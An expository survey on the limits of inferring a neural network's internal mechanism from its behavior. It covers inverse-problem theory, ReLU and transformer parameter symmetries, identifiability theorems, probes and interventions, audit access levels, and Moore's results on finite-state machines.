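# Limits on inferring a neural network's internal mechanisms from its external behavior

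## What does it mean to infer a mechanism from behavior?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Developers set these numbers by training, an automatic procedure that changes them gradually until the network's outputs on example data score well. The network's mechanism is the steps by which it turns an input into an output. Nobody writes these steps down. Its behavior is the outputs it gives for different inputs, which anyone who can run the network can record. Inferring the mechanism from behavior means working out the steps from a record of inputs and outputs. This is difficult because quite different steps can produce the same record.

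Geophysicists have long faced the same problem, since they must infer the Earth's interior from measurements at the surface. The theory of inverse problems, which developed from problems like this, has exact terms for what such measurements can determine, and these terms also apply to neural networks.

### Weights, activations and outputs

A network's adjustable numbers are called its weights, or parameters, and they normally stay the same after training ends. Most networks compute in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them and passes the results on. The numbers passed between layers are called activations, and they change with every input. The last layer produces the output, which in a language model is a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next.

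Between the weighted sums, the network applies a simple nonlinear function, meaning one whose graph is not a straight line. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. Without a nonlinear function, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. Most language models also contain attention heads, several to a layer, which move information between positions in a text. For example, a head can bring a name from the beginning of a sentence to its last word. How much information the head takes from each position depends on the text.

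A network's weights and architecture (the layout of its layers and heads) determine a function, which assigns an output to every possible input. This function determines the outputs in the behavioral record, which is the finite set of inputs people have tried and the resulting outputs.

Inference runs backwards along this chain, and each step back is ambiguous. Suppose a network computes y = x, and we have only recorded its outputs for the inputs 1, 2 and 5. The record fits y = ReLU(x) just as well, since the two functions differ only below zero. Now suppose further tests establish that the function is y = x everywhere. A single connection of weight 1 computes this function, but so does a network with two hidden units (units between input and output) that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), with one unit for positive inputs and one for negative, and no input can distinguish the two networks by their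 outputs.

### The levels of a mechanism

Philosophers of science define a mechanism as a set of entities and activities whose organization produces some phenomenon (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, 2025). This definition doesn't specify how large the entities are. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain trained networks by their internal workings, have proposed mechanisms of several sizes.

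*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that researchers trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 + 5 = 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract twelve. The network instead learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which express numbers through waves, and the researchers understood this only afterwards. One can make claims about such a network at five levels.

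| Level | What the claim is about | Example for clock addition |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The values of the parameters | This connection has weight 0.7 |
| Representations | How activations encode information | The activations encode each number as a set of sines and cosines |
| Circuit | Which components produce the behavior | These heads and neurons suffice for the answer |
| Algorithm | The sequence of operations | The network combines rotations; it does not add and carry |
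| Objective | What the computation is for | The outputs serve to get the sum right, not to repeat common answers |

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies a coarser scheme from cognitive science, the three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982. The computational level describes the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level describes the representations and procedures it uses, and the implementation level describes their physical realization, which in a network means weights and units. The computational level matches the table only loosely, because Ku and colleagues start from the training objective, which the developers chose and therefore know. Whether the trained network pursues that objective, or any objective, is a separate question.

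Evidence can settle a claim about a network's mechanism at one level of description and leave a claim at another level unsettled. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size while the components that carried it out changed. Two networks may therefore use different attention heads to implement the same algorithm, so a claim that a mechanism is or is not recoverable is incomplete unless it specifies the level. Some researchers hope to find a single correct way to divide a network into parts, but Williams and colleagues doubt that one exists and would judge each division by the understanding, prediction and control it supports. We need not resolve that dispute here, as long as each claim states which differences between mechanisms count.

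### Behavior, probes and interventions

Behavioral evidence consists only of a network's inputs and outputs. Other evidence requires access to the network's activations and comes in two forms, which support different conclusions.

A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to read some property off a network's activations. To test whether a language model represents the fact that a sentence is in the past tense, the researcher labels a few thousand sentences as past or not, runs the network on them, stores the activations of one layer, and fits a simple classifier that predicts the label from those activations. If the classifier does well on new sentences, that layer contains information about tense, but the network may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues note that probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output, and they would use probing only to generate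 hypotheses.

In an intervention, experimenters change a network's activations during a run and record the effect on the output. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses interchange interventions on pairs of prompts that differ in which of two names occurs twice. The correct continuation is the name that occurs once, so "Mary and John went out, and John gave the keys to" should be followed by "Mary", and the version that repeats Mary's name should be followed by "John". While the model processes one prompt, the experimenters replace the outputs of selected attention heads at the last position with the outputs those heads had on the other prompt. If the model now ranks the other prompt's answer above the original one, the selected heads carry the information that decides between the names.

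Experiments of this sort are the usual way to find a circuit, a subset of a network's components that researchers hold responsible for a given behavior. Researchers then check, among other things, the circuit's faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces what the whole network does. An effect on the output shows that a component matters to the behavior, but not what operation it performs, as Hu and colleagues stress. The rest of the network may also partly compensate for the disturbance, in which case the size of the effect does not reflect that component alone.

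Recording a system's internal activity can help distinguish mechanisms that produce the same behavior. He and colleagues built two small systems of noisy on-off units. In one, the units feed back into each other; in the other, signals only travel forward along a chain. When an experimenter sets the input and reads the output two updates later, both systems give exactly the same probabilities, so no number of such trials can distinguish them. If the feedback system is the true one, recording a single interior unit with a sensor that errs one time in ten brings the expected odds in its favor to 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. Recording all four units does so in about four. This is a favorable case because the experimenter has only two candidates and knows both completely. With an open list of candidates, one recording may exclude only a few.

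### Forward and inverse problems

The textbook *Parameter Estimation and Inverse Problems* (2013) writes the relation between cause and data as

G(m) = d

where m is the unknown, d the data, and G the forward map, the rule that takes any candidate m to the data it would produce. The forward problem is to compute d from m. For a network this is easy: load the weights, run the inputs, note the outputs. The inverse problem is to find m from d.

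*A tutorial on the Bayesian statistical approach to inverse problems* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of inverse problem. One is to identify a system's parameters from pairs of inputs and outputs. The other is to reconstruct an unknown input from an output when the parameters are known. Recovering a hidden prompt from a chatbot's reply would be an example of the second kind. Inferring a mechanism is a form of parameter identification, but the unknown may be a circuit or an algorithm rather than a list of numbers.

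In 1902 the mathematician Jacques Hadamard defined a well-posed problem as one whose solution exists, is unique, and is stable, meaning that a slight change in the data changes the solution only slightly (Ismail-Zadeh, Castelli and colleagues, *Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation in Earth Sciences*, 2023). A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed, and inverse problems often are.

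No solution exists when no candidate reproduces the data exactly. The textbook's example is a thrown object whose height observers measure with some error. No parabola passes through all the measured points, so they settle for the closest one. The same can happen with a network when the investigator assumes the wrong architecture.

Uniqueness is the condition that matters most for mechanisms, and a scale shows why. Put two parcels on it together, one of 3 kilograms and one of 1. The scale reports 4. It would report 4 for parcels of 1 and 3 kilograms as well, or 2 and 2. In the notation above, m is the pair of parcel weights and G adds its two entries. Add (1, −1) to any pair and the sum does not move:

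G(3, 1) = 4, G(1, −1) = 0, so G((3, 1) + t(1, −1)) = 4 for every number t.

With t = −2 the pair becomes (1, 3). The null space of the problem is the set of changes to the unknown that leave every measurement unchanged. Here (1, −1) spans it, meaning that every such change is a multiple of (1, −1). All the candidates that produce the same data form an equivalence class, in this case all pairs that sum to 4. Repeating the combined weighing will not shrink this class, but weighing one parcel alone will.

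An assumption will also narrow the possibilities to one answer. Someone who assumes that the parcels are equal gets only (2, 2), even if the assumption is false. Such assumptions are prior information, which is what the investigator takes to be true of the unknown before seeing the data. For networks, this might be the architecture or a preference for simple mechanisms.

As with addition on the scale, multiplication in a network lets different internal settings produce the same output. Let an input x pass through one hidden unit with weight a and then to the output with weight b, with no ReLU, so that y = bax. The settings a = 2, b = 3 and a = 6, b = 1 both give y = 6x, but the hidden activation is 2x in the first network and 6x in the second. The equivalence class is the curve ab = 6 rather than a straight line. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) demonstrates the effect in a two-layer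 linear network with more units. A random walk through the weight settings that solve the task continuously changes the weights and hidden representations without changing the output. Even complete knowledge of that network's outputs would not be enough to determine its weights or representations.

A problem can have a unique solution and still be unstable, so that a small error in the data greatly changes the solution. If the parcels are also weighed on a second, slightly faulty scale that counts the second parcel at 1.001 times its true weight, the pair (3, 1) gives readings of 4 and 4.001 kilograms, and no other pair fits them. But if the second reading is off by just two grams, at 4.003, the only solution becomes (1, 3). *Toward Well-Posed Problems in the Social Sciences* (2026) measures this instability by the condition number, the largest factor by which a relative error in the data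 can grow in the solution. For the two scales it is about 4,000, which makes the problem nearly useless in practice even though it is formally well-posed.

In other problems the factor has no upper limit. Ismail-Zadeh and colleagues give the example of inferring the past temperatures along a rod from its present ones. Diffusion smooths out fine ripples in temperature, so running the equation backwards amplifies them. In their example, two present temperature profiles that differ by no more than 0.2 at any point can imply profiles one unit of time earlier that differ by more than 14 billion, and finer ripples produce even larger differences. The standard remedy, due to Andrey Tikhonov, is to accept only solutions below some fixed size, and that limit is again prior information.

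### Finding an answer and judging it

An investigator with an ill-posed problem can nearly always produce an answer, but the answer may say little about the system being studied. In *Emerging Directions in Geophysical Inversion*, Valentine and Sambridge illustrate this by trying to infer the radius and density of a planet's core from the planet's total mass, its outer radius and the density of its outer layer. In units where the planet's radius and the outer density are both 1, a mass of 4.76 fits a core of radius 0.5 and density about 2.1, but also a core of radius 0.8 and density about 1.3. Computer searches for the best fit from two different starting points end at different cores. When Valentine and Sambridge add a penalty that favors small cores with a density close to that of the outer layer, both searches end at the same core. They agree because of the penalty, and the other cores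 still fit the measured mass as well as they did before.

A good fit provides an estimate of the solution but does not show how far the data determine it. Valentine and Sambridge distinguish three strategies. One can look for a single best model, a collection of models that fit the data, or properties that every acceptable model must share. In the scale example, every acceptable model gives the same sum for the two weights, but the difference between them can vary. For the third strategy, geophysicists use the resolution kernel, which shows what blurred average of the unknown the data determine.

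Statisticians describe this in terms of identifiability. An unknown is identifiable if the available observations determine it uniquely or, more usefully for networks, up to differences the researcher has chosen to ignore. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should treat explanations of networks as inferences from finite traces of computation, and separates four ways such an inference can go wrong. First, researchers may measure something other than what the claim is about, as when they take a probe's success at predicting a concept as evidence that the network computes it. Second, even the best explanation of the permitted kind may fit the network poorly. Third, limited samples and random seeds cause estimation error, which more data of the same kind reduces. Fourth, several incompatible explanations may fit equally well. This is non-identifiability,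 and more data of the same kind does not resolve it. The paper's title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found significant responses in a dead salmon shown photographs of people. Correcting for the number of comparisons removes that error, but no such correction can distinguish two mechanisms with the same outputs.

### Who needs the inference, and why look inside

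Ku and colleagues point out that companies keep the weights and training data of many leading systems private, so outsiders have to infer how these systems work from behavior alone, much as psychologists had to before there were brain scanners.

Auditors, who examine AI systems on behalf of regulators, customers or the public, are often in the same position. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes three grades of access. Black-box access means sending queries and reading outputs. White-box access adds the weights and activations, so an auditor can interpret the model, attack it more effectively or train it further. Outside-the-box access covers documents, data and the developer's own test results. The paper concludes that the last two allow far more scrutiny than queries alone. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*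 (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because it works for any kind of model and its results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. Black-box access is therefore useful for learning how the system responds to the inputs tried, but much less useful for learning whether some untried input would set off a different response.

Researchers with full access to a network also use its behavior to choose which hypotheses to test with resource-intensive experiments. Williams and colleagues object to treating behavioral study as a lesser alternative to mechanistic work, because errors and edge cases can indicate a particular algorithm. For example, Ku and colleagues report that when GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but 17% if it was 29. Exact counting would not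 explain that gap, but training to predict text would, because 30 is more common in writing than 29. The result makes exact counting unlikely but doesn't show which procedure GPT-4 used.

*Gears vs Behavior*, a well-known essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, makes the general case for looking inside a system. Its example is a sealed gearbox with a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. With enough measurements, a statistical model can predict the wheel's motion from the crank's very precisely without revealing whether the box has three gears or five. The essay gives four reasons why the gears matter even to someone who cares only about the wheel. First, seeing the gears allows confident predictions immediately. Second, internal measurements provide an extra test when behavioral data are scarce. Third, someone may attach a motor that turns the crank faster than it turned in any of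 the measurements. Fourth, the box may have a switch, never used before, that disconnects the gears. For a language model, the motor corresponds to prompts unlike any in the tests, and the switch corresponds to further training. The essay concedes that a model of behavior alone can predict very well when data are abundant, inputs are familiar and the system doesn't change.

Behavior can still be evidence about the mechanism inside the box. If the wheel's motion depends only on the crank's current position, and not on its earlier positions, the box probably contains no significant flywheel. Prior knowledge makes more detailed inferences possible. In the nineteenth century, the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times and found small but definite biases. In 1979, the physicist E. T. Jaynes reanalyzed Wolf's data using some knowledge of how dice are made: they are roughly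 cubes, the hollowed pips make some faces lighter than others, and the last cut in manufacture is the hardest to get even. He concluded from the frequencies that the white die was slightly short along the axis from the 3 to the 4, and that the pips had shifted its center of mass. The axis could be checked with calipers if the die were found. Without his prior knowledge of dice, Jaynes could not have inferred anything about the die's shape from the frequencies of its six faces.

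## If every output could be observed, would the weights be determined?

Jaynes could infer the shape of a die from its rolls because he already knew how dice are made. For a neural network, the corresponding knowledge is the architecture. Suppose an observer knows the architecture and can see the exact output for any input. This is the best case for inference from behavior, since the observer in effect knows the network's whole function. The observer still can't determine the exact weights, because some changes to them affect no output. In many ReLU networks, however, the function determines every weight except for the order and scale of the hidden units. In other ReLU networks, the function leaves more undetermined, and mathematicians have proved much less about the transformers behind language models.

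### Reordering and rescaling

Besides its weights, each unit usually has a bias, a constant that it adds to its weighted sum. A unit with weight 2 and bias −1 computes ReLU(2x − 1). If the output layer multiplies the result by 3, we can halve the unit's weight and bias, double the output weight, and get the same function:

3·ReLU(2x − 1) = 3·ReLU(2(x − 0.5)) = 6·ReLU(x − 0.5).

Multiplying a hidden ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c, leaves the network's outputs unchanged because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z). Each hidden unit can be rescaled independently. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their biases and their incoming and outgoing weights, also preserves the outputs. A layer of ten units therefore has 3,628,800 possible orders that all produce the same outputs.

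Changes to the weights that don't change the network's function are called parameter symmetries. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the known ones. Reordering and rescaling units make little difference to a claim about mechanism, since the units keep the same roles. Mathematicians therefore call a ReLU network identifiable if every other network with the same architecture and function is a reordered and rescaled copy of it.

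### Reading weights from kinks

The graph of 3·ReLU(2x − 1) is flat up to x = 0.5 and then rises with slope 6. In general, v·ReLU(wx + b) has a kink at x = −b/w, where the slope increases by v|w|. The position of the kink therefore gives the ratio of bias to weight, and the change in slope gives the product of the outgoing weight and the size of the incoming weight. Together they determine the unit up to scale, except for the sign of w, which determines the side of the kink on which the unit is active. Negating both w and b keeps the kink and changes the function only by a straight line, because ReLU(−z) = ReLU(z) − z. For a single unit, the graph still shows the sign of w, because it is flat on the side where the unit is inactive.

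With two inputs, the kink lies along the straight line w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b = 0. The direction of this line gives the ratio of the two weights. With more inputs, the kink lies along a flat surface.

Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, extended this method to networks with several hidden layers, where the boundaries of deeper units bend. Take two first-layer units, ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), and a second-layer unit that adds twice the first to the second and subtracts 1:

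ReLU(2·ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1).

Where x₁ is negative, the first unit is off, and the second-layer unit switches on at the horizontal line x₂ = 1. Where both inputs are positive, it switches on at the line 2x₁ + x₂ = 1, which has a slope of −2. The two lines meet at x₁ = 0, where the first unit switches on. This bend in the boundary shows that the second-layer unit is in a later layer than ReLU(x₁), and the slope of −2 shows that its two weights are in the ratio 2 to 1.

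Their algorithm queries the network along long line segments to find points on the boundaries where the output's slope changes. It fits a flat surface to the boundary around each point, then checks whether the boundary still follows that surface far away. If it does, the boundary belongs to a first-layer unit, and if it has bent away, it belongs to a deeper one. Counting the flat boundaries gives the number of first-layer units, and following the bent ones gives the weights of later layers. In tests, the algorithm reconstructed the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks.

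The proof behind the algorithm needs two main conditions. The slope of the output must change whenever a unit switches on or off, and the boundaries of any two connected units must cross somewhere, because otherwise there is no bend to measure. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) points out that the proof rules out only other networks that meet these conditions, so a network that violates them might still compute the same function.

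### Kinks that leave no trace

In the two-unit network for y = x, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), we can move both kinks from 0 to 1, add 1 to the output, and still have the same function:

ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x) + 1 = (x − 1) + 1 = x.

At the kink, the slope of the first term rises by 1 and the slope of the second falls by 1, so the sum stays straight. Moving both kinks to any other position c gives the same function if c is added to the output. But the move changes which units are active. For the input 0.5, the first unit is active and the second is off when the kinks are at 0, and the reverse is true when they are at 1. A change like this, which leaves the function unchanged but is more than reordering and rescaling, is called a hidden symmetry.

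Sometimes the kinks are visible but the direction of the units is not. Consider a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and is flat elsewhere. Two different pairs of units produce it:

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(1 − x) + 1.

Both units on the left are active for large x, and both on the right are active for very negative x. Reversing the direction in which each unit is active changes the function by a straight line, and here the slopes of the two lines cancel. Grillo and Montúfar note that such cancellations can make the reconstruction fail even when Rolnick and Körding's two conditions hold.

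These two examples depend on exact coincidences, which a slight change to one weight would destroy. Other hidden symmetries are sturdier. The function ReLU(x − 1) has at least two versions with one unit in each of two hidden layers:

ReLU(ReLU(x) − 1) = ReLU(ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.5).

The first-layer kink lies at 0 in one version and at 0.5 in the other. Neither kink appears in the output, because the second unit stays off until x reaches 1. Small changes to the weights would alter the function slightly, but the first kink could still move without changing the function further.

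Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, describe four ways in which hidden symmetries arise:

- A unit may never switch on, in which case its weights can vary without effect.
- Two units in consecutive layers may never be active together, so that the weight between them does nothing.
- A later unit may be off wherever an earlier kink lies, as in the example just given.
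- The activations of a layer may all lie in a flat slice of the space available to them, and then the boundary of a unit in the next layer can tilt around that slice.

### From tanh networks to the 2026 theorem

The first uniqueness theorems concerned networks with smooth S-shaped activation functions instead of ReLU. In 1992 Héctor Sussmann gave conditions under which a network with no superfluous units is the only one that computes its function, up to simple symmetries. In 1994 Charles Fefferman gave conditions under which the function computed by a tanh network determines both its architecture and its weights. Rescaling is impossible for tanh, but reversing the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

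In 2020, Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert proved a result for ReLU networks whose layers never get wider from input to output. In some region of weight settings, the function determines the weights up to the order and scale of the neurons, provided that the only alternatives considered are generic networks, meaning those without exact coincidences among their weights.

Grillo and Montúfar removed both restrictions in May 2026. They proved that every fully connected ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has a nonempty open set of weight settings that are identifiable among all settings of that architecture. A set is open if, along with each setting, it contains all settings close enough to it. They ruled out rivals with coincidences by comparing dimensions. Networks with coincidences produce a lower-dimensional family of functions, much as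 a curve has a lower dimension than the plane around it, so one can choose an open set of networks whose functions avoid that family. It is not known whether the result extends to architectures with a layer of width 1, and Grillo and Montúfar conjecture that some of those have no identifiable settings.

The theorem also gives the functional dimension of an architecture, which is the largest number of independent ways small changes to the weights can change the function. It equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. A network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has 6 weights and 3 biases in the hidden layer and 3 weights and 1 bias at the output, for a total of 13 parameters. Each hidden unit can be rescaled without changing the function, so 13 − 3 = 10 independent changes remain. Reordering the hidden units does not reduce this number, because it cannot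 be done through small changes to the weights.

It would be natural to suspect that hidden symmetries occur only in networks with more units than they need. Grillo and Montúfar constructed counterexamples. In the last hidden layer they placed two units whose incoming weights and biases are all positive. The activations that reach these units are never negative, so both units are always on and ReLU has no effect on them. Call their activations u₁ and u₂, and suppose that an output uses the combination pu₁ + qu₂. Then

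pu₁ + qu₂ = p(u₁ + 0.1u₂) + (q − 0.1p)u₂,

so a network whose first unit computes u₁ + 0.1u₂ can produce the same output with adjusted outgoing weights. Apart from rescaling, there are two independent ways to mix the units like this. Neither unit is superfluous, however, because the outputs need two independent combinations of the earlier activations. Such networks exist in every architecture with at least two hidden layers, at least two units in every layer (input and output included) and at least four in the last hidden layer. They too fill an open set, so one architecture can have a region where the function determines the weights and another where it does not.

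### How many networks are identifiable?

An open set has positive volume, but it can be a small part of all possible weight settings, and training may end somewhere else. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, worked out exactly which networks fail in one family of architectures. These networks have two hidden layers, and the first has at least two units but no more than there are inputs. Leaving aside exact coincidences, such a network is unidentifiable if and only if the signs in its second hidden layer match one of three patterns:

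1. Some unit has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias, so it never switches on.
2. Some unit has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias. It never switches off, and one can raise its bias and lower the biases at the output to compensate.
3. There is one first-layer unit from which every second-layer unit receives a positive weight, while all their other weights and biases are negative. That first-layer unit's boundary can then shift unseen, as in the example with kinks at 0 and 0.5.

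If each hidden layer has two units and the signs are random, about 53% of the networks are identifiable. Each second-layer unit has two weights and a bias, which gives eight sign patterns, two of them all positive or all negative. Both units avoid those two patterns with probability (3/4)² = 18/32, and the third condition removes another 1/32, leaving 17/32. With ten units in each hidden layer, the share is above 99%, according to bounds that Gegenfurtner and colleagues derived.

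In deeper networks the share can be far smaller. Grigsby and colleagues used a standard initialization method to draw 5,000 random weight settings for each of several architectures. For each setting, they estimated how many independent changes to the function were possible. If this number is below the maximum, the network has hidden symmetries. The table gives the percentage that reached the maximum among networks with as many inputs as units in each hidden layer.

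| Hidden layers | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

The true percentages may be somewhat higher, because estimates from a finite sample of inputs can only be too low. However, reaching the maximum rules out only gradual hidden changes, not sudden ones such as turning around both units of the ramp. The networks were also untrained. Grillo and Montúfar list the size of the identifiable region as an open problem, and proving that the region exists does not show whether a particular trained network lies inside it.

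An observer who knows the whole function can sometimes tell whether it determines the weights without seeing the true ones. If a candidate network reproduces the function exactly and is identifiable, the true network must be a reordered and rescaled copy of it. For the family of networks that Gegenfurtner and colleagues studied, testing whether a candidate is identifiable mostly involves checking the signs of its parameters.

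### The freedom inside attention heads

Transformers, the architecture of most language models, have additional symmetries in their attention heads. Write the activations at position i of a text as a row of numbers xᵢ. A head multiplies xᵢ by a query matrix Q and the activations xⱼ at another position by a key matrix K. It then compares the two results to get a score for how much information position i should take from position j:

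score = (xᵢQ)(xⱼK)ᵀ = xᵢ(QKᵀ)xⱼᵀ,

where ᵀ means that rows and columns trade places. Only the product QKᵀ affects the score. For any invertible matrix G, one can replace Q by QG and K by K(G⁻¹)ᵀ, because

QG(K(G⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = QGG⁻¹Kᵀ = QKᵀ.

If queries and keys are single numbers, this is the same freedom as in the network y = bax. If they are lists of 64 numbers, G has 64² = 4,096 entries, which can take any values that keep G invertible.

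The information that the head moves passes through two more matrices, a value matrix V and an output matrix O. The head adds up the rows xⱼVO, weighted according to the scores, so V and O again affect the output only through their product. Replacing V by VH and O by H⁻¹O, for any invertible H, leaves the output unchanged. Zhao and colleagues note that reordering the heads within a layer also leaves the layer's output unchanged.

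A transformer's function therefore cannot determine the individual numbers in a query, key or value. For instance, whether the third number in a head's query encodes grammatical gender depends on an arbitrary choice of G, but QKᵀ is the same for every G. Many current models leave less freedom because they rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position in the text before comparing them. This rules out most choices of G but does not restrict H.

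A list of symmetries shows how a network's weights can change without changing its function. Showing that the function determines everything else about the weights requires a proof that the list is complete. Zhao and colleagues describe such proofs for several kinds of network, including tanh networks, but none for transformers. Grillo and Montúfar's theorem covers only fully connected ReLU networks. These results therefore don't prove that a deep transformer's function determines QKᵀ and VO in each layer.

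### What the scores reveal about the last hidden layer

Much more can be proved about the network's output layer. A language model computes a score for every word in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Each score is a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer, and an observer can exploit this simple form.

Suppose that the last hidden layer had a single unit and the vocabulary had three words, with output weights 1, 2 and 3. An activation of 2 would give the scores (2, 4, 6), and every other list of scores would also be a multiple of (1, 2, 3). If the observer saw both (2, 4, 6) and (2, 4, 7), the layer would need at least two units, because neither list is a multiple of the other. In general, with M units, every list of scores is a weighted sum of M fixed lists, so at most M of the observed lists can be linearly independent, meaning that none of them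 is a weighted sum of the others. The observer can collect scores for more inputs until the number of independent lists stops growing. That number is the width of the layer, unless its activations or output weights use fewer dimensions than they could.

The method requires scores for every word in the vocabulary, and the vocabulary must be at least as large as the layer is wide, as it normally is in language models. Biases at the output can raise the count by one. An observer who sees probabilities instead of scores can take their logarithms, each of which equals the word's score minus a constant shared by all words. Subtracting one reference word's logarithm from all the others removes this constant.

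The outputs also determine a good deal about the activations themselves. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two models of this form give equal probabilities, their last-layer activations are the same up to an invertible linear map. Let f(x) be the list of M activations for input x, and let g(y) be the list of output weights for word y, so that the score of y is g(y)·f(x), the sum of the products of matching entries. For two words y and z,

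log p(y|x) − log p(z|x) = (g(y) − g(z))·f(x).

If a second model with activations f′ and output weights g′ gives the same probabilities, then

(g′(y) − g′(z))·f′(x) = (g(y) − g(z))·f(x).

Now choose M pairs of words and write the M differences in output weights as the rows of a matrix, D for the first model and D′ for the second. The M equations become D′f′(x) = Df(x). If both matrices are invertible, it follows that

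f′(x) = D′⁻¹D f(x).

The matrix D′⁻¹D does not depend on x, so the same linear map converts one model's activations into the other's for every input.

The proof assumes that both last layers have the same width M, that the probabilities agree exactly, and that the vocabulary contains M pairs of words with independent differences in both models, which requires at least M + 1 words. Roeder and colleagues show that the standard form of GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models, fits the theorem.

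When a linear map relates the last layers of two models, any weighted sum of activations in one layer equals some weighted sum in the other. A linear probe for a sentence's tense in one model can therefore be converted into a probe for the other. Individual units need not correspond, because an activation in the second model may be the sum of two activations in the first. Distances and angles between activation vectors can also differ.

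The argument does not extend to earlier layers, because the proof uses only the values of f(x), not how the network computes them. Suppose the last hidden layer receives the number x from two units below it. Those units could have their kinks at 0 or at 1, as in the two versions of y = x. For an input of 0.5, a different unit would be active in each case, but the last-layer activations and all the probabilities would be identical.

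## What is lost when the data are finite or inexact, or the architecture is unknown?

The uniqueness results for ReLU networks assume that the observer knows the architecture, sees the output for every input, and reads each output exactly. Someone testing a real network has a finite record, often of rounded probabilities or sampled words, and may know little about the architecture. When these assumptions fail, many more mechanisms fit the data, though other assumptions can rule some of them out.

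### Finite records and machines of unknown size

Consider again the ramp that rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1. Two units in a row can produce it just as well as two side by side:

ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)).

At x = 0.5 the inner unit gives 0.5 and the outer one gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. At x = 2 the inner unit gives 0 and the outer one gives 1. So even an observer with the function's complete graph can't tell whether the network computes it in one step or two. With two or more inputs, the observer can often infer the number of layers from the bends in the boundaries, but only after finding all the boundaries, and no finite set of queries is guaranteed to find them all.

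The mathematician Edward Moore studied sequential machines, which have a finite number of internal states. Each input symbol moves the machine from one state to another, and each state has a fixed output. In 1956 Moore proved that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would give the same results in that experiment but behave differently in another.

Suppose testers press a lamp's button up to ten times in a row, restart the lamp and repeat this, and it never lights up. The lamp could be a machine with a single dark state, or one with twelve states that counts the presses and lights up at the eleventh. A longer experiment would exclude the second machine, but not one that needs more presses than the experiment includes.

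The same thing happens with neural networks. Suppose a network gives 3 for the input 1 and 9 for the input 2. If we know that it has one hidden unit and no bias at the output, these two readings determine the function. The unit must be active at both inputs, so both readings lie on the line 6x − 3, and the function is 6·ReLU(x − 0.5). But if the network may have three more units, they could add

h·(ReLU(x − 1.2) − 2·ReLU(x − 1.5) + ReLU(x − 1.8)),

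which is a spike between 1.2 and 1.8 and zero everywhere else. Neither reading changes, whatever the value of h. Further readings would confine the spike to a smaller gap without ruling it out.

For deeper networks of known architecture, earlier work described in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2023) gives conditions under which a well-chosen finite set of inputs determines the weights up to rescaling, but only among settings close to the true ones. The paper's own theorem has no such restriction, but it requires two networks to agree exactly on a whole region of inputs. If they do, and one of them meets a condition on how its boundaries cross the region, the two have the same weights up to the order of neurons and rescaling, so they also agree on inputs outside the region.

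Moore's theorem no longer applies once the number of states has a known limit. If two machines with at most n states each ever give different outputs to the same inputs, they do so on some string of at most 2n − 2 inputs. The proof starts by grouping the states of both machines by output. There are at least two groups, because otherwise the machines would always give the same output. Round k then splits any group whose states give different outputs after some string of k inputs. If a round splits nothing, no later round can split anything either. Each round before that adds at least one group, and 2n states can form at most 2n groups, so the splitting ends within 2n − 2 rounds. Someone who knows n and can restart the machine can therefore learn its complete behavior by trying every string of that length.

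However, the number of strings grows exponentially. Suppose a lock has two buttons and a combination of 20 presses, and jams at the first wrong press until someone resets it. The lock needs only 22 states: one for each number of correct presses from 0 to 20, and one for being jammed. But it has 1,048,576 possible combinations, so a tester who tries 100,000 of them has less than a one in ten chance of opening it.

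If the complete behavior is known, choosing the smallest machine that produces it gives a unique answer, apart from the names of the states. That machine has one state for each class of equivalent input histories, where two histories are equivalent if every continuation produces the same outputs after both. For a lamp that is on after an odd number of presses, the classes are "odd" and "even". But the actual lamp might count presses in a cycle of four and light up at one and three. The two-state machine would then be wrong about the lamp's mechanism, even though it reproduces the behavior exactly.

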